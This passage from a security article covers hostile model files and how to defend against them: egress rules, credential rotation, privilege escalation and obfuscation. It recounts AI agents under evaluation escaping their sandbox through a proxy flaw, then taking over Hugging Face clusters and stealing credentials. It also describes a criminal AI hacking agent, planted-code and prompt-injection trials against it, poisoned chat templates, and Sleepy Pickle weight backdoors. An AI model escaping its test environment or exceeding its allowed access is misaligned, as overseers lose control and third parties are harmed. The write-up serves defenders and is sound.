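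Blocking uploads prevents a payload from leaving results on the hub, but the payload can still read instructions there. The proxy can prevent this too by permitting only approved repositories, each at a fixed revision. Without a fixed revision, a hostile model's author could add new instructions to its repository after the model has passed review.

| Rule for the loader | Reverse shell to attacker's server | Polling attacker's server | Messages on a paste site | Messages on the hub |
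|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block incoming connections only | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Allow outgoing traffic on port 443 only | Stopped on other ports | Stopped on other ports | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Deny all outgoing traffic | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, as are downloads |
| Allow the hub only | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Allow the hub, but block uploads at a proxy | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Results stopped, instructions not |
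| Allow only approved files at fixed revisions | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

In the table, "the hub" means only the servers that deliver model files. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are small applications written by its users, and Elastic reports that the July intruder sometimes relayed traffic through them. If the administrator permits every site Hugging Face runs, a payload may be able to reach the attacker through such a relay.

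Logging refused connections is useful even when the rules work. A server with one legitimate destination has no reason to contact any other, so a single refused connection deserves investigation. A developer's laptop contacts hundreds of sites a day, so a short list of allowed destinations and an alarm for every refused connection are both impractical. Loading unfamiliar models on a separate, restricted machine avoids the problem.

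The proxy can also have flaws that a payload can exploit, and the risk grows with the number of things the proxy does. In the July incident, the agent's test environment at OpenAI let it reach the internet mainly through a proxy that fetched software packages. According to the account quoted by Schneier on Security, the agent escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that proxy.

A firewall at the edge of an organisation's network does not handle traffic between machines inside it, so the deny-by-default rule has to apply at the machine or pod that loads the model and cover internal addresses, including the metadata service. SecureLayer7, a security testing company, recommends dividing the network into segments so that an attacker with a reverse shell on one machine can reach few others.

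Which program enforces the rule also matters. Hugging Face's dataset loader would fetch data only from a list of addresses, and Elastic reports that this list blocked the agent's early attempts to make the loader contact the cloud metadata service. The agent then found a way to run its own code in the pod and reached the metadata service from there. The list applied only to the loader's fetches, so it didn't affect code that opened its own connections. A firewall outside the pod could have applied the same restriction to both the loader and the agent's code.

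## Data exfiltration

OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", using the wording of the US standards institute NIST. A payload that opens a password file has accessed the passwords, but it has not exfiltrated them unless it also sends them out of the system.

Few machines record every file a program opens, so after an incident the owner usually has to assume that the payload read everything it could. Finding out whether any of that data left the machine is often easier, because network records may show it.

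Exfiltration is the transfer of stolen data out of a system, and it can use the same connection that carries the attacker's commands. For example, an attacker with a reverse shell can type a command that displays a file, and the contents come back over that connection. MITRE catalogues this separately from exfiltration through a legitimate web service, where the data takes a different route from the commands.

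The js-logger-pack trojan of April 2026 used separate routes for commands and stolen data. Satou found that its operator sent commands from a rented server. When instructed, the trojan compressed the requested folder, uploaded it to a private dataset on Hugging Face, and notified the server when the upload had finished, so the server never had to store the stolen folders. Blocking uploads to Hugging Face would have closed that route, but the operator would still have controlled the machine and had other commands for reading its files.

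### What a thief would take

The sizes below are illustrative, except the one in the last row, which follows from the size of the model. The times are based on an assumed transfer rate of 10 megabytes (MB) per second.

| Data | Example size | Time to send | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 4 KB, a few tokens and keys | Less than a millisecond | Access to other systems in the victim's name |
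| Prompts and customer data | 200 MB, or 100,000 records of 2 KB | 20 seconds | Personal details and business secrets, to sell or use for fraud |
| Training data | 20 GB, a company's own documents and images | 33 minutes | Material that was costly to collect, and any private facts in it |
| Model weights | 140 GB, for 70 billion parameters | 3.9 hours | A working copy of the model |

Credentials are small, but for most organisations they are the most valuable data to lose. A stolen token may open a database or a cloud account that holds far more than the machine it came from. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports findings by the security firm Check Point that criminals have been using an AI agent to collect credentials and signing certificates. A signing certificate lets its holder publish software that appears to come from the certificate's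 owner. In Elastic's account of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the intruder stole credentials before moving between clusters.

The value of the other items depends on the victim. Weights that anyone can download are worth nothing to a thief, but a company that trains its own frontier models may own nothing more valuable than their weights. Training data ranges from a few megabytes of examples to collections larger than any model. Prompts can be more valuable than they seem, because people paste contracts, medical questions and sometimes passwords into them, and a payload on the server that answers them may be able to read them all.

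### What volume alarms can catch

The time for the weights comes from a short calculation:

1. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.
2. 140 GB is 140,000 MB, which takes 14,000 seconds to send at 10 MB per second.
3. 14,000 seconds is about 3.9 hours.

A 4 KB set of tokens is 35 million times smaller and fits in a single web request.

A volume alarm alerts staff when a machine sends out more than a set amount of data. Suppose the limit is 1 GB a day to any one destination. A thief copying the weights at 10 MB per second would trigger the alarm after 100 seconds, with less than 1% of the file sent. Copying the customer records in the table would not trigger it. The tokens, at 4 KB, are 250,000 times below the limit. Lowering the limit enough to catch them would not help, because many ordinary web requests are just as large and would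 set off the alarm all day.

The alarm has to count only outgoing data, since a server that loads models routinely downloads 140 GB. It also needs to recognise legitimate uploads, such as backups of a model in training. Some cloud servers can send 1 GB per second, which is fast enough to copy out the whole model in 140 seconds, so the alarm is of little use there unless it also cuts the connection.

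Thieves can send data more slowly or in smaller pieces. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* lists StealBit, a data-theft tool whose users can set its sending rate to avoid detection, and a group that splits its archives into parts. Spreading out a transfer is much easier with 200 MB of customer records than with the model's weights, which would take more than 140 days to send at less than 1 GB a day. The payload would have to stay in place all that time, and an alarm that added up traffic over several weeks would still detect the transfer.

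A thief also doesn't always need all 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to half a byte, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, reduces it to 35 GB, which takes 58 minutes to send. If a company has adapted a public model, it may keep its changes in an adapter, a separate file that is often only a few hundred megabytes. The thief can steal the adapter and download the public model legitimately.

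With stolen credentials, a thief can also avoid a large transfer from the machine that loaded the hostile model, which has to send out only a token. Companies often keep a copy of their weights in cloud storage or a private repository. A thief with the right token can download that copy from anywhere, or transfer it to another account with the same cloud provider, which MITRE lists as a separate technique. The storage service may have a record of the download, so defenders need to watch its logs as well.

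### The fake models of 24 November 2026

ARTEX is an AI agent for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using it against organisations worldwide since at least August. In one set of attacks they copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms.

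The tool kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of its control pages exposed on the internet between June and late November, most of them new since the withdrawal. Many of the pages belong to researchers and authorised testers, and the count repeats any page that moved to another server, so the total doesn't show how many criminals use the tool.

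In its report *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an ARTEX agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the fake Llama model that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup, the payload read the environment variables of its own process and of the first process in the container. It also took any Kubernetes service-account token it could find and noted the machine's running processes, disks, network routes and graphics processors.

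The payload then encoded everything as text and saved it as a new file in a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. The payload had no command channel, and the attacker needed no server to receive the data. A firewall would register the upload as a connection to Hugging Face, the site the model had come from.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had uploaded it. It sent data to the hub, including the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. From these, JFrog learned that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of relays that routed traffic through home internet connections. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

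ARTEX's design helps explain the accident. The Hacker News reports that, in the set-up two security teams tested, ARTEX ran commands in the same container that held its operator's passwords and keys. One team, NebuSec, set up decoy websites and got the agent to run planted code in 33 of 36 trials, usually during an ordinary task such as copying a repository. The agent followed none of the eight plain instructions that NebuSec planted. On 24 November, the agent ran untrusted code where that code could read credentials, a mistake that developers also make.

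The account uploaded nine malformed repositories between its two fake models to test how a loader handled tokenizer files. The second model's payload looked for stored models and for the settings of databases and messaging software, apparently to target one particular model-serving platform. The campaign is better evidence that the method works than that it has done harm. Both payloads sent what they collected only to the hub, and no outside victim's data appeared there, which is fairly good evidence that they stole nobody's data in the hours they were online.

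### Downloading from a hub without uploading to it

An allowlist is a list of destinations that a machine may contact. Most allowlists permit everything a listed site offers. If Hugging Face is on the list, a compromised model could upload stolen data there, because anyone can open an account and store files. A server that loads models has to read from Hugging Face but rarely needs to write to it, so its owner can allow downloads and block uploads.

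A common precaution is to give the server a read-only token for the hub, so that a payload that steals the token can't change the organisation's own repositories. A read-only token would not have stopped the November payload, which carried a token for the attacker's account. The hub received a valid request to save a file to a repository that account was allowed to change, so only the network between the server and the hub could have blocked it.

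ThreatRoundup recommends a proxy rule that blocks only the type of request that saves files to a model repository. This rule fits the November case but is too narrow in general, because the js-logger-pack trojan used datasets. It is safer to refuse every request except those the loader needs for its downloads.

A rule against uploads is more reliable than searching outgoing data for secrets, because it works whatever the file contains. The November payload encoded the data it took, and the LiteLLM stealer encrypted what it took, so a filter searching for text that looks like a key could have missed both.

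MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) notes that data theft through a popular web service is harder to spot if machines on the network already use that service, and lists web proxies as a countermeasure. But a proxy can enforce a rule against uploads only if it decrypts the traffic. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, and someone has to deal with them. The proxy also handles passwords and private messages in readable form, so a break-in there could be worse than the theft it was meant to prevent. Decrypting traffic from employees' laptops exposes their banking, medical and personal correspondence to the employer. These are good reasons not to decrypt all of an organisation's traffic just to protect the few machines that load models.

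These objections are much weaker for a server that only loads models. Nobody reads personal email on it, and most of what it downloads is public. Decryption also adds little processing time, since a modern processor can decrypt a 140 GB model in a few minutes at most. The organisation's own hub token will be exposed to the proxy, which is another reason to make that token read-only.

An organisation that objects to decrypting traffic can use an internal mirror instead. A separate machine downloads approved models, and the loaders can read from that machine but cannot write to it or contact the hub. A payload then has no route to the attacker's repository. However, the organisation has to approve models and secure the mirror itself, since the flaw that let OpenAI's agent escape in July was in a similar internal store.

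### Why rotating credentials matters more than deleting the model

Deleting a hostile model is sensible once investigators have a copy, but it only prevents the payload from running again. A token the model has already sent out still works, because the service that accepts it checks whether it is valid and usually can't tell who is presenting it. Rotating the token, which means issuing a new one and cancelling the old, stops the stolen copy from working. LiteLLM's October compromise began with a key that the company had taken offline but never cancelled.

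People other than the original thief may also have a stolen credential, and they may use it even if the thief does not. HiddenLayer found that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face's production configuration and credentials for several services were in repositories that anyone could read. OpenAI says its agents had also used publicly exposed third-party credentials in the attack.

The order of the work matters. The js-logger-pack trojan recorded keystrokes, and its operator could log users out of their browsers to make them type their passwords again. Someone who changed a password on that machine would have handed over the new one. A safer sequence is:

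1. Disconnect the affected machine from the network, without wiping it.
2. From a clean machine, replace and cancel every credential the loading program could have read. Start with those that can publish software or create other credentials.
3. Check the services those credentials open for activity since the model was loaded.
4. Rebuild the affected machine.

Satou similarly advises victims of js-logger-pack to replace cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and anything saved in a browser, and to check their source-code records for changes they didn't make. Replacing stolen credentials may not be enough, because a thief may have used one to create another, and cancelling the original does not always remove the new one. The Hacker News lists an application granting itself new credentials among the behaviours defenders should watch for with ARTEX and similar tools.

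Rotating credentials can be disruptive, since any program still using an old key stops working, but waiting for proof of theft is risky. A payload of this kind can send the data out within seconds of loading, in a request too small to trigger an alarm based on traffic volume. Unless the owner has good evidence that the machine could not send anything out, it is safer to assume that the credentials have been stolen.

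An owner can also make most stolen credentials useless, which isn't possible with anything else in the table, such as customer records, training data or weights. Some credentials can't be changed, including the phrase that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, so the wallet's owner has to move the money to a new one before the thief takes it.

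## Privilege escalation

A payload escalates its privileges when it gains authority that the loading program did not have at the start. An action counts as escalation if the system would have blocked the loading program from doing the same thing under its own account at the moment of loading. Otherwise, the payload has only used the authority it inherited, however much harm it does.

Suppose Alice loads a hostile model on her workstation. The payload reads her SSH key, as any program she runs can, and uses it to log in to a server where she has an ordinary account. This is lateral movement but not escalation, because Alice could already log in there. On the server, the payload finds a script containing the administrator's password and uses it to become administrator. This step is escalation, and it was possible without a software bug because somebody had left the password in a file that ordinary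 users could read.

### Four boundaries

On Linux, the administrator account is called root and can read or change almost everything on the machine. A container hides the host's files and other programs from the code inside it. In a cluster, each host is called a node and has its own identity, separate from those of the pods it runs. Shared AI services need a further boundary because they run models from many customers on the same machines.

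| Step | What permits it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user to administrator | An unpatched flaw in the operating system, or an administrator's credential that ordinary users can read | Prompt patching; keeping administrators' credentials off the machine |
| Container to host | A privileged container, access to the host's disk, or a flaw in the software that starts containers | Cluster rules that refuse privileged pods; prompt patching |
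| Host to cluster | A node identity with broad rights, or powerful credentials belonging to other pods on the node | Narrow rights for nodes; keeping sensitive pods on separate nodes |
| One customer to another | Storage, image stores or accounts that customers share without checks on who is asking | Separate credentials and storage for each customer |

A payload doesn't have to take these steps in order. If it finds a credential for the whole cluster while inside a container, it doesn't need to take over the host.

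### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best documented escalation from a hostile artifact began with a dataset rather than a model. Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. In July 2026, hostile datasets gave an intruder control of some of these workers, and from there it reached several of the company's internal clusters. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the intruder was a group of AI agents it was evaluating for cybersecurity skills.

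Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show a peak of 7,677 actions on 11 July, a Saturday, nearly twice as many as on any other day. The total is a measure of how busy the agents were. It includes work on an outside machine that they used as a base, so it overstates what happened inside Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and gives this sequence:

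1. On 11 July an agent published a dataset in HDF5, a format in which one file can refer to data stored in another. A worker followed the reference to files on its own disk and returned their contents, including production credentials from its environment variables. No hostile code had run yet.
2. Later that day an agent used a template in a dataset's configuration to run a command on a worker. The worker rendered the template without a sandbox, the same kind of mistake as in SGLang. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.
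3. An agent in control of one worker used Kubernetes' own functions for issuing tokens and managing pods to enter a privileged program on the same node. From there it became root on the node.
4. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret it listed about 54 destinations and gained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to one cluster.
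5. Early on 12 July, agents created a privileged pod in another connected cluster, with the host's disk available inside it. LiteLLM's payload had tried the same thing in March, but here the pod is known to have run.

The first two steps gave an outsider considerable access, but they were not escalation because the worker was already entitled to read its own files and use its own credentials. Step 3 is escalation from container to host, and step 4 is escalation because the access tool's secret gave access to a cluster that the worker's own account could not reach. OpenAI also describes the access in step 4 as read-only, so "administrator-equivalent" probably refers to how much the agent could see, not what it could change. The access in step 5 was not read-only. Less than 13 hours passed between the first command in a single worker and this point.

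The agents then collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and VPN (the private network that staff and machines use to reach internal services). They enrolled an outside machine in the VPN, which got them past the network restrictions around the company's source code, and downloaded four private repositories. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, confirms that an agent used a stolen key. It thinks workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With this method, a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on, so nobody has to store a long-lived key that could be stolen.

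On 13 July the agents also altered a private source repository and opened a draft proposal, which made the repository's automated build run their code. The proposal was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached a release. This was arguably the most dangerous moment of the intrusion, because a successful change to Hugging Face's software could have spread to the people who install it.

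#### What the agents accessed and what Hugging Face fixed

The harm to customers was small compared with the privileges the agents had gained. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, they accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the cybersecurity tests they were trying to solve. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches of the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

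The harm was limited more by the agents' goal than by Hugging Face's defences. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and mostly ignored everything else, whereas a thief with the same access would have had no reason to stop at five datasets.

Hugging Face announced its repairs on 16 July. It closed both routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and cancelled and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its admission controls, the rules a cluster applies before starting a pod, which can block step 5 directly. Since much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

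Closing the two routes keeps out an intruder who uses the same flaws, but the next hostile dataset may use a different flaw. Narrowing the workers' rights would be the more durable repair, because steps 3 and 4 depended on what a worker could do once it was running hostile code. The announcement mentions "additional guardrails" on the clusters but does not specify whether they include such limits.

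### Would a hostile model have got as far?

After the first command ran, nothing in steps 3 to 5 depended on the file being a dataset. As with the LiteLLM package, a hostile model loaded in the same place would have had the same privileges.

The attacker got in differently, however. Hugging Face's workers process files from strangers, so nobody at the company had to pick the hostile dataset, whereas a hostile model runs on a company's own server only if somebody chooses it. The first step was also specific to datasets, because a preview service returns part of a file's contents to anyone who asks. These differences affect how easily an attacker gets in, but not how far the attacker can go afterwards.

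A more serious objection is that most payloads are fixed in advance, like the part of the LiteLLM payload that tried to create privileged pods. The agents, by contrast, tried thousands of things, failed at many, and changed their approach according to what they found. A hostile model could follow a route like the one through Hugging Face only if it opened a command channel or its author already knew the cluster well.

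A pod that loads models is about as dangerous as one of Hugging Face's dataset workers was if its account has similar rights and its payload can receive instructions. Many model servers have much less authority than those workers had, so the comparison overstates their danger.

In April 2024, researchers at Wiz showed that a malicious model could escalate its privileges inside Hugging Face's Inference API, a service that lets visitors try models on its website. They copied GPT-2, an old and harmless language model, altered it to open a reverse shell when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

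The researchers then made a more convenient version. It answered ordinary questions normally, but when a message contained a preset keyword, it ran a command and returned the output as its answer. Commands and output passed through the Inference API, so this version didn't need an outgoing connection to the researchers' server.

The model ran in a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service. From the pod, the researchers queried the cloud metadata service and obtained the node's identity. The cluster accepted that identity, so they could list the pods and read secrets that would have let them move further. This is privilege escalation because the node's identity is meant for the node's own management software and has rights that the pod lacks. The same query on a single rented machine would only have used a right that had already been granted.

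Wiz recommended limiting how many network hops the metadata service's replies can travel. If the limit is low enough, replies reach programs running directly on the node but not programs inside its pods.

Two years later, the dataset workers could still get their node's credentials from the metadata service. But when one of OpenAI's agents tried to use them, it could read only the node itself and its pod, and the cluster refused its requests for broader listings and for secrets. The node's narrow rights blocked the step that had worked for Wiz in 2024. The other agents got further through the worker's service account, which could read the access tool's secret even though a dataset processor has no obvious need for it. Restricting one identity doesn't help much if a payload can use another with broader rights.

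### Other shared AI services

Most first-hand research on malicious models and privilege escalation concerns services that run many customers' code. These services are unusually exposed because letting users run AI models is "equivalent to executing arbitrary code", according to Wiz researchers quoted by SC Media. An ordinary web service can treat running a stranger's code as a failure, but a model-hosting service does it routinely. It therefore has to keep customers isolated from each other even when one of them is hostile.

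Wiz found a second weakness at Hugging Face in 2024, in the part of Spaces that builds applications from users' instructions. The researchers could do little from a finished application, which ran in a restricted environment, but the build process was less isolated. It had access to an internal registry of container images shared with other customers, and the researchers found they could overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a hostile copy. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the problems and adopted its products for finding vulnerabilities and misconfigurations.

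The most far-reaching result came from SAP AI Core, a service from the German software company SAP for training and running models. Wiz's researchers started with an ordinary customer account and a legitimate training job. They bypassed Istio, software that controls traffic between pods, and reached SAP's internal network. Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers' data* reports that they gained administrator rights on SAP's cluster and access to customers' private files and cloud credentials. They could also have altered container images that other customers used.

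The boundary between customers failed in SAP AI Core, and the exposure went well beyond the AI service because the cloud credentials opened customers' accounts at other companies. According to SecurityWeek's *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, Wiz reported five flaws in January and February 2024, and SAP had patched them all by 15 May. Wiz's *SAPwned* states that no customer data was compromised. SC Media counts this as the third failure of customer separation that Wiz had found, after those at Hugging Face and Replicate, which also runs customers' models.

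#### Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. In November 2024, *ModeLeak* described two ways to gain privileges on the platform, both found by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The first used a custom job, which is the customer's own code that runs while a model is being trained. The job ran under an account that Google managed, and by default this account could read and write all the storage in the customer's project and read all its database tables. Because the job had the account's permissions rather than the user's, a user who was allowed only to create custom jobs could reach data that the project's owner had never opened to them, even when the system worked as designed.

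The second attack began with a poisoned model. A model exported from Vertex AI specifies the container image that should run it, and the researchers substituted their own image. When they deployed the altered model in a test project, it opened a reverse shell. The account it ran under was read-only, so their attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But they could download the images of every other model deployed in the project. They could also copy the adapters of the project's fine-tuned language models, which Google's own interface would not let a user export.

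The boundary that failed here was between one customer's models, not between customers. A company that deployed a poisoned model from a public hub could have had its private models stolen. Read-only accounts prevent sabotage but may still permit this kind of theft. Google fixed both problems, and the researchers had taken models only from their own test project.

Unit 42 returned to Vertex AI in 2026 and found a flaw that did allow attacks between customers. Google's upload software chose a predictable name for the storage folder for a customer's model and did not check who owned a folder of that name. An attacker who knew the customer's project name could create the folder first, receive the upload and quickly swap in a malicious model. Unit 42 traces the attack to the missing ownership check. The swap can get a hostile model loaded by a customer who trusts it because they made the original.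 It happens before any payload runs, so it isn't escalation by a payload.

Another investigation that year found that AI agents deployed on Vertex AI could be used to attack the customer's wider Google Cloud environment. Unit 42 reports that Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. The change only helps customers who read the documentation and then restrict those accounts.

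### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

Most AI models run on graphics processors, and most of those come from NVIDIA. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives programs inside containers access to these processors by running setup code on the host, with high privileges, each time such a container starts. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in this setup code, CVE-2025-23266. A malicious container could make the code run the attacker's instructions, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that this gave the attacker full root access to the host. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

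This broke the isolation between the container and the host. On a machine that several customers share, it could also break the isolation between customers, because an attacker with root access to the host can read the data and models in every container there.

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* describes an attacker who exploits the flaw by supplying the container image. A hostile pickle file loaded inside an image that the victim built would not be able to exploit it, because the vulnerable code runs while the container is starting, before anything inside it loads a model. The flaw therefore mattered most to cloud services that accept customers' own images. It could also matter where a model comes with its own image, as in Unit 42's test on Vertex AI, though that test did not involve this flaw.

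Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists the fixed versions as Container Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1. GPU Operator is NVIDIA's software for managing graphics processors in clusters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation on 18 July 2025, according to its assessment in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266*. The flaw had been public for only days by then, so this is weak evidence about what happened later.

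Patching removes this flaw, but every container on a machine still shares the host's kernel, so another flaw of the same kind would have the same effect. A service that runs strangers' images has good reason to use stronger isolation than an ordinary container.

### When the loader is already an administrator

Suppose a researcher logs in to a GPU server as root, because that was the easiest way to install the drivers, and then loads a malicious pickle file. The payload can read every user's files, replace the server's programs, and install a backdoor that starts whenever the machine does. It doesn't need to escalate privileges, because it runs inside the researcher's Python process, which already has root access.

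The definition excludes the worst case, a payload that runs as root from the start. Counting every payload that ends up as root would combine two situations that need different repairs. A payload that starts under an ordinary account and becomes root has exploited a flaw or found a credential, and the defender has to find out which. If the payload was root from the start, there may be nothing to patch, and the repair is to load models under an account with fewer rights.

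The distinction also affects detection. Elastic recommends alerts for the creation of privileged pods, unusual token requests and rapid reading of cluster secrets, all relevant to the steps the agents took at Hugging Face. The payload on the researcher's server does not need to do any of these things, so a security team that watches only for escalation could miss the incident or rate it as minor.

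Root access inside an ordinary container gives control of the container's contents, but not of the host machine. Many container images run their programs as root unless the builder specifies another account. During the July campaign, OpenAI's agents gained root in a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing service, and used the container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform's isolation held, and the agents did not get out of the container into the host machines.

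Running the container as privileged removes much of that protection. A payload that runs as root in a privileged pod can usually take control of the node without exploiting a vulnerability. Whether this counts as escalation depends on what the administrator had already made available to the pod. If that included the host's disk, the loader could write to it from the start. To find out the worst that a hostile model could do, an administrator should therefore check the rights of the pod that loads it before looking for flaws that might add to them.

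## Code that hides its purpose until it runs

Administrators who have limited what a loader may do will still want to check whether a particular model is hostile, usually by scanning its files or by loading it on a test machine and watching what it does. Runtime obfuscation, which conceals what code does until or while it runs, makes both checks less reliable. Its four forms differ in where the harmful code is when someone inspects the file.

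| Method | Where the harmful code is during a scan | What the scan misses | What an observer of the running program still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding undone only in memory | In the file, compressed or encrypted | Text and byte patterns it would otherwise recognise | Everything the decoded code does |
| Code fetched after loading | On another machine | Everything except the instruction to fetch it | The download, then whatever the new code does |
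| Code that acts only under certain conditions | In the file, sometimes in plain view | Whether the conditions will ever hold | At most the check, until the conditions hold |
| Artifact changed after publication | Not yet uploaded | The entire later version | Nothing, until someone loads the later version |

Encoding, which also hid the LiteLLM payload, conceals a program's text but not its actions. A payload has to open a password file to steal it, no matter how many times the payload was encoded.

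Downloaded code is harder to investigate because the attacker can withdraw or replace it. HiddenLayer found that the fake OpenAI repository's script downloaded a program for stealing credentials. But Düzgün could not recover the script that agents would have downloaded by following the instructions in the "timdedid" templates, so nobody has established what it would have done.

### The Mir2k models

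Most real attacks combine these methods. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a new Hugging Face account named Mir2k uploaded two GGUF models on 22 and 24 November 2026. It advertised them as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. The account also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B.

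Both models answered questions normally, and both files contained a Windows trojan. A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that give the position of each tensor. Loaders read the data at those positions and ignore anything after the last tensor, which is where Mir2k put the trojan. This method doesn't work with safetensors files, because the loader rejects a file that the tensors don't fill exactly.

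One file held the trojan as an ordinary program. The other held a compressed copy, which lacked the byte patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a Windows program. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Düzgün's tests, in which neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files.

The trojan could not start itself, and at first nothing else in the files would start it. The chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models. On 26 November the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A user who ran that command would extract the trojan from the model file on their disk and start it.

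Anyone who downloaded a model before that day therefore has the trojan but not the command that starts it. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads of the two models by 27 November. Its figures suggest more than a third of these came in the final day, so those copies probably included the new template.

Once started, the trojan can steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, although KIberblick notes that it can't read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It marks its own process as critical to Windows, so ending it crashes the machine. KIberblick advises disconnecting the computer from the network instead.

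Nearly everything published about the trojan comes from Düzgün, who mainly read the program rather than running it. Local Model Watch found no confirmation from Hugging Face, but the company has disabled both repositories and the three from "timdedid". Faisal says it disabled them for breaking its content policy.

### Whether this counts as load-time execution

"Nothing happens just from loading these files," according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A person had to paste the command into PowerShell, or an agent with command-line access had to run it. Mir2k's templates contained no attempt to break out of the engine that renders them. According to JFrog, such an attempt would fail anyway in Ollama, a popular program for running GGUF models, and in llama-cpp-python from version 0.2.72.

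One could object that the distinction makes little practical difference, since the trojan arrived inside the model and the model's output started it. People paste commands from chatbots every day, and an agent may run them without asking for approval.

But the distinction affects which defences work. Restricting the program that loads the model also restricts a payload that runs at load time, but the Mir2k trojan runs with the permissions of whoever runs the command. If Alice loads the model in a restricted container and then pastes the command it suggests into an ordinary PowerShell window, the trojan runs outside the container with all of her permissions. The container would help only if it also kept her other programs from reading the model file, because the command has to find the trojan in that file.

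Replacing the template in the file with one that somebody has reviewed does work. Local Model Watch points out that Ollama and llama.cpp, the program on which much GGUF software is based, allow this. The trojan stays in the file, but the model no longer prints the command. The reviewer should examine the template in the downloaded file, because a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, as Pillar Security warned after describing poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025.

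Düzgün also released a tool, gguf-radar, that finds data after the last tensor and can rebuild the file without that data, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested it and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation, which is reasonable for software that was two days old.

### Altering a model in memory

In the Mir2k models, a working model served as cover for a program that attacked the computer. A payload can also attack the model itself. Trail of Bits suggested this in 2021 and demonstrated it in June 2024 with a technique called Sleepy Pickle, which it described in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*. A pickle file holds an ordinary model and a payload. When a user loads the file, the payload changes the model in memory, either by overwriting some of its weights or by replacing the functions that handle its input and output.

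The researchers tried the first approach on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. They used a known editing method to calculate a small change to the weights that would make the model say drinking bleach cures flu, while keeping its other knowledge intact. The payload applied the change during loading only if the computer's clock was set to a particular time zone. It added less than 0.1% to the file's size.

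In another demonstration, the payload replaced the function that produces the model's answers. The new function recorded what users typed and returned all of it to anyone whose message contained a secret word. As with the keyword model that Wiz ran at Hugging Face, the recorded text leaves in the application's normal replies, so egress control wouldn't stop it.

The technique changes the model's weights only after loading, so comparing the stored weights with the original publisher's would show no difference. Trail of Bits says that the technique leaves no trace on the disk, but the pickle file still contains the payload, and a scanner that reads pickle instructions may find it.

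Sleepy Pickle has features of both hostile code and hostile weights. Its payload runs when the model is loaded, and loading the same weights without the payload gives the original model. Once the payload has run, however, the loaded model behaves like one with a backdoor, and an observer who watches only for new processes and connections may see nothing unusual.

If a program converts a pickle to safetensors by loading it in the ordinary way, the payload runs first, and the program may then save the altered weights. The new file would contain no hostile code, but its backdoor would be permanent. A restricted loader, now PyTorch's default, prevents this by blocking the payload's functions, so the 2024 attack is harder to carry out today.

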